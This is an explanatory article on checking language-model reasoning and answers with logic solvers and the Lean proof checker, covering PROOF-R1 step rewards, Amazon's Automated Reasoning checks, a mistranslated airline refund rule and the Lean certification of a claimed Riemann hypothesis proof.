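
A solver can also check a model's reasoning during training. Training on final answers alone rewards a model for a right answer even when its argument is bad. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents PROOF-R1, a training method that also rewards individual steps.

Suppose managers and engineers both have access to a building, and Alex is an engineer but not a manager. A model might generate the step "Alex is not a manager, so Alex has no access". To test it, the solver takes the facts the step relies on and adds the opposite of its conclusion, "Alex has access". These can all be true together, so the conclusion does not follow and the step fails. If the step is instead "Alex is an engineer and engineers have access, so Alex has access", adding "Alex has no access" produces a contradiction, so the step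 passes.

In PROOF-R1, each step must list the facts it uses, its conclusion and the logical rule that connects them. A step earns 0 if its format is wrong, 0.1 if its conclusion doesn't follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step names the wrong rule or makes no real progress, and 1 if it passes every check. Later steps can rely only on conclusions that the solver has accepted. The training program also traces the final answer back through the listed facts and gives credit for a correct answer only to steps that contributed to it.

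| Test | Accuracy before → after | Steps that pass the format, logic and rule checks |
|---|---|---|
| ProverQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3% → 54.0% | 9.2% → 23.0% |
| ProverQA, GLM-Z1-9B | 71.8% → 89.3% | 52.5% → 87.3% |
| FOLIO, after training on ProverQA | 88.9% → 90.9% | 38.9% → 59.7% |
| ProofWriter, after training on ProverQA | 80.9% → 94.9% | 51.8% → 85.5% |

The share of steps that passed the solver's checks rose more than answer accuracy in every row. An experiment with another model, Qwen3-8B, suggests that training with these checks caused the difference. On ProverQA's hard problems, removing them from training lowered accuracy only from 92.6% to 90.3%, but lowered the share of steps that passed from 90.2% to 57.7%. Weaker models still write mostly invalid proofs after training, and Qwen2.5-7B had a pass rate of only 19.4% on the same problems.

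These problems give their premises in both logic and English, so the results don't measure translation between the two. A model's written reasoning also may not show all the computation behind its answer, so checking the text does not check the internal state.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Company policies are written in ordinary language. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a policy into logic and tests a chatbot's answers against the translation. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the approach in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues evaluated the service in a paper with the same title.

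Language models first turn the policy document into a set of rules, which people can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into a claim of the form "if these facts hold, then this follows". A solver compares the claim with the rules only if the three translations are logically equivalent.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits that cost $0.60 per dollar, but using them limits the discount to 25%. Finally, the park adds a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no.

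Without credits, the price is $22.50 after the discount, $32.50 with the fee and $35.75 with tax, which is too much. With credits, it is about $28.13 after the smaller discount and $38.13 with the fee. The visitor can cover $15 of this with credits that cost $9. The visitor then spends about $32.13 in total, or $35.34 with tax, and can get in. The solver finds both cases and reports that the answer does not follow from the policy. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

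An and colleagues' main test used 563 answers to questions about written policies, of which 377 were correct. Most of the other 186 were correct answers that the researchers had altered, for instance by removing a necessary condition. They checked each answer three times. Nobody corrected the translated policies by hand. The table gives the error rates in both directions for this method and some alternatives.

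| Method | Bad answers wrongly approved | Correct answers not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 1.8% | 85.1% |
| The same, two of three agree | 2.5% | 83.1% |
| The same, one translation | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| Language models as judges, three votes agree | 5.4% | 67.6% |
| One language model as judge, with extended thinking | 8.8% | 45.0% |
| Logic-LM | 5.9% | 81.4% |
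| LINC, another solver-based system | 0.2% | 93.4% |

An and colleagues describe the service as more than 99% sound, but they define soundness in their own way, as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. The service made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives 99.4%. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%. Someone who has just received an approval needs to know how often approvals are wrong. In this test, 10 of the service's 179 approvals were wrong, or about one in 18.

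The service is also very cautious and withholds approval from more than five out of six correct answers. This may be sensible for a bank or an airline, which can send an unapproved answer to a person or back to the chatbot for revision. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

The table casts some doubt on how much the solver itself contributes. With one translation, the service makes nearly the same trade-off as three language models that judge the answers directly. Requiring three translations to agree accounts for most of the remaining reduction in wrong approvals. But unlike the judges, the solver can provide the rules behind each verdict for a person to inspect.

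### A correct proof of the wrong rule

In the same work, An and colleagues translated an airline's refund policy. An early section says that passengers who don't travel get no refund if their flight operated. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers the airline refused to let on board. The automatic translation turned the early sentence into a rule without exceptions.

Suppose the airline refuses to board a passenger, the flight leaves, and a chatbot tells the passenger that no refund is due. The solver's verdict depends on which rules the translation contains.

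| Translated rules | Solver's verdict on "no refund" |
|---|---|
| No refund if the flight operated and the passenger didn't travel | proved, so approved |
| The same rule, plus "refund if the airline refused boarding" | contradiction |
| No refund in those circumstances *unless an exception applies*, plus the boarding rule | disproved, so rejected |

In the first row, the solver looks for a case in which the flight operated, the passenger didn't travel and a refund is due. The rule excludes every such case, so the proof is correct. But the airline does owe the refund, because its actual policy differs from the rule.

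An and colleagues found the result in the second row. The two rules cannot both hold for this passenger, so no situation fits the facts, and a solver that only looked for counterexamples would find none for either "no refund" or "refund". The service therefore checks for contradictions before it looks for proofs. This check works only because the translation included the exception. If the translation had missed the later section, the rules would have been consistent.

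People then spent several hours correcting the translation. Wrong approvals fell from two to none out of 18, and approvals of correct answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. These numbers are small, and about two-thirds of the test questions were available during the corrections. People also had to settle points that the policy leaves open, such as whether a passenger who travels after a five-hour delay can still claim a refund.

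Kong and colleagues argue that a system remains trustworthy when a language model does the translating, because a sound solver still certifies every answer the system accepts. The solver's guarantee holds for the formula, but in the first row of the table the solver certifies a false statement about refunds.

Several methods look for mistranslations, but most would miss this one. Asking three models to translate the chatbot's answer doesn't help, because all three translations are checked against the same faulty policy. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula into English and back into logic, then test whether the two formulas are equivalent. The refund rule would probably pass because it is faithful to the sentence it was translated from, even though it wrongly ignores another part of the document.

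Testing the solver's verdicts can also miss the faulty rule, because the rule gives the right answer when a passenger oversleeps. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites recent work on detecting wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

The quality of a translation is difficult to measure. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates English into a logic of time, with operators such as "always" and "until", and uses automata to compare candidate formulas. Its developers had to discard 48.43% of the existing benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. When they applied the system to driving law, the main obstacle was a lack of symbols for the things the law mentions. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to write a claim in checkable form.

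### When the statement is already formal

Experts have already written many mathematical statements in logic and checked them, and for these the verdict of a solver or proof checker is very strong evidence. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every step.

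On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
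2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers all accepted it.

The last point matters because a checker can itself be faulty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog post that set out these four criteria, mentions an earlier bug in Lean's kernel. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The checks also ran on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

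None of this required any knowledge of Claude's internal states, such as which units represent prime numbers, or of whether its written reasoning was honest. The same checks would work on a proof written by a person or by a program that produced text at random. They also don't explain the mathematics. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

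The first and third grounds are easy to overlook, because Lean will accept a valid proof of any statement, including one that nobody meant to prove. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results, many with Lean code. Xena, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), points out that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture.

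If a new formal statement and a trusted one are both true, proving that each implies the other doesn't show that they mean the same thing (*SemantEq*, 2026). For example, "there are infinitely many primes" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are about different things, but each logically implies the other because both are provable. A stronger prover makes the problem worse because it can find such proofs for more pairs of statements. For the Riemann hypothesis, the two comparison tools avoided this problem by confirming that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
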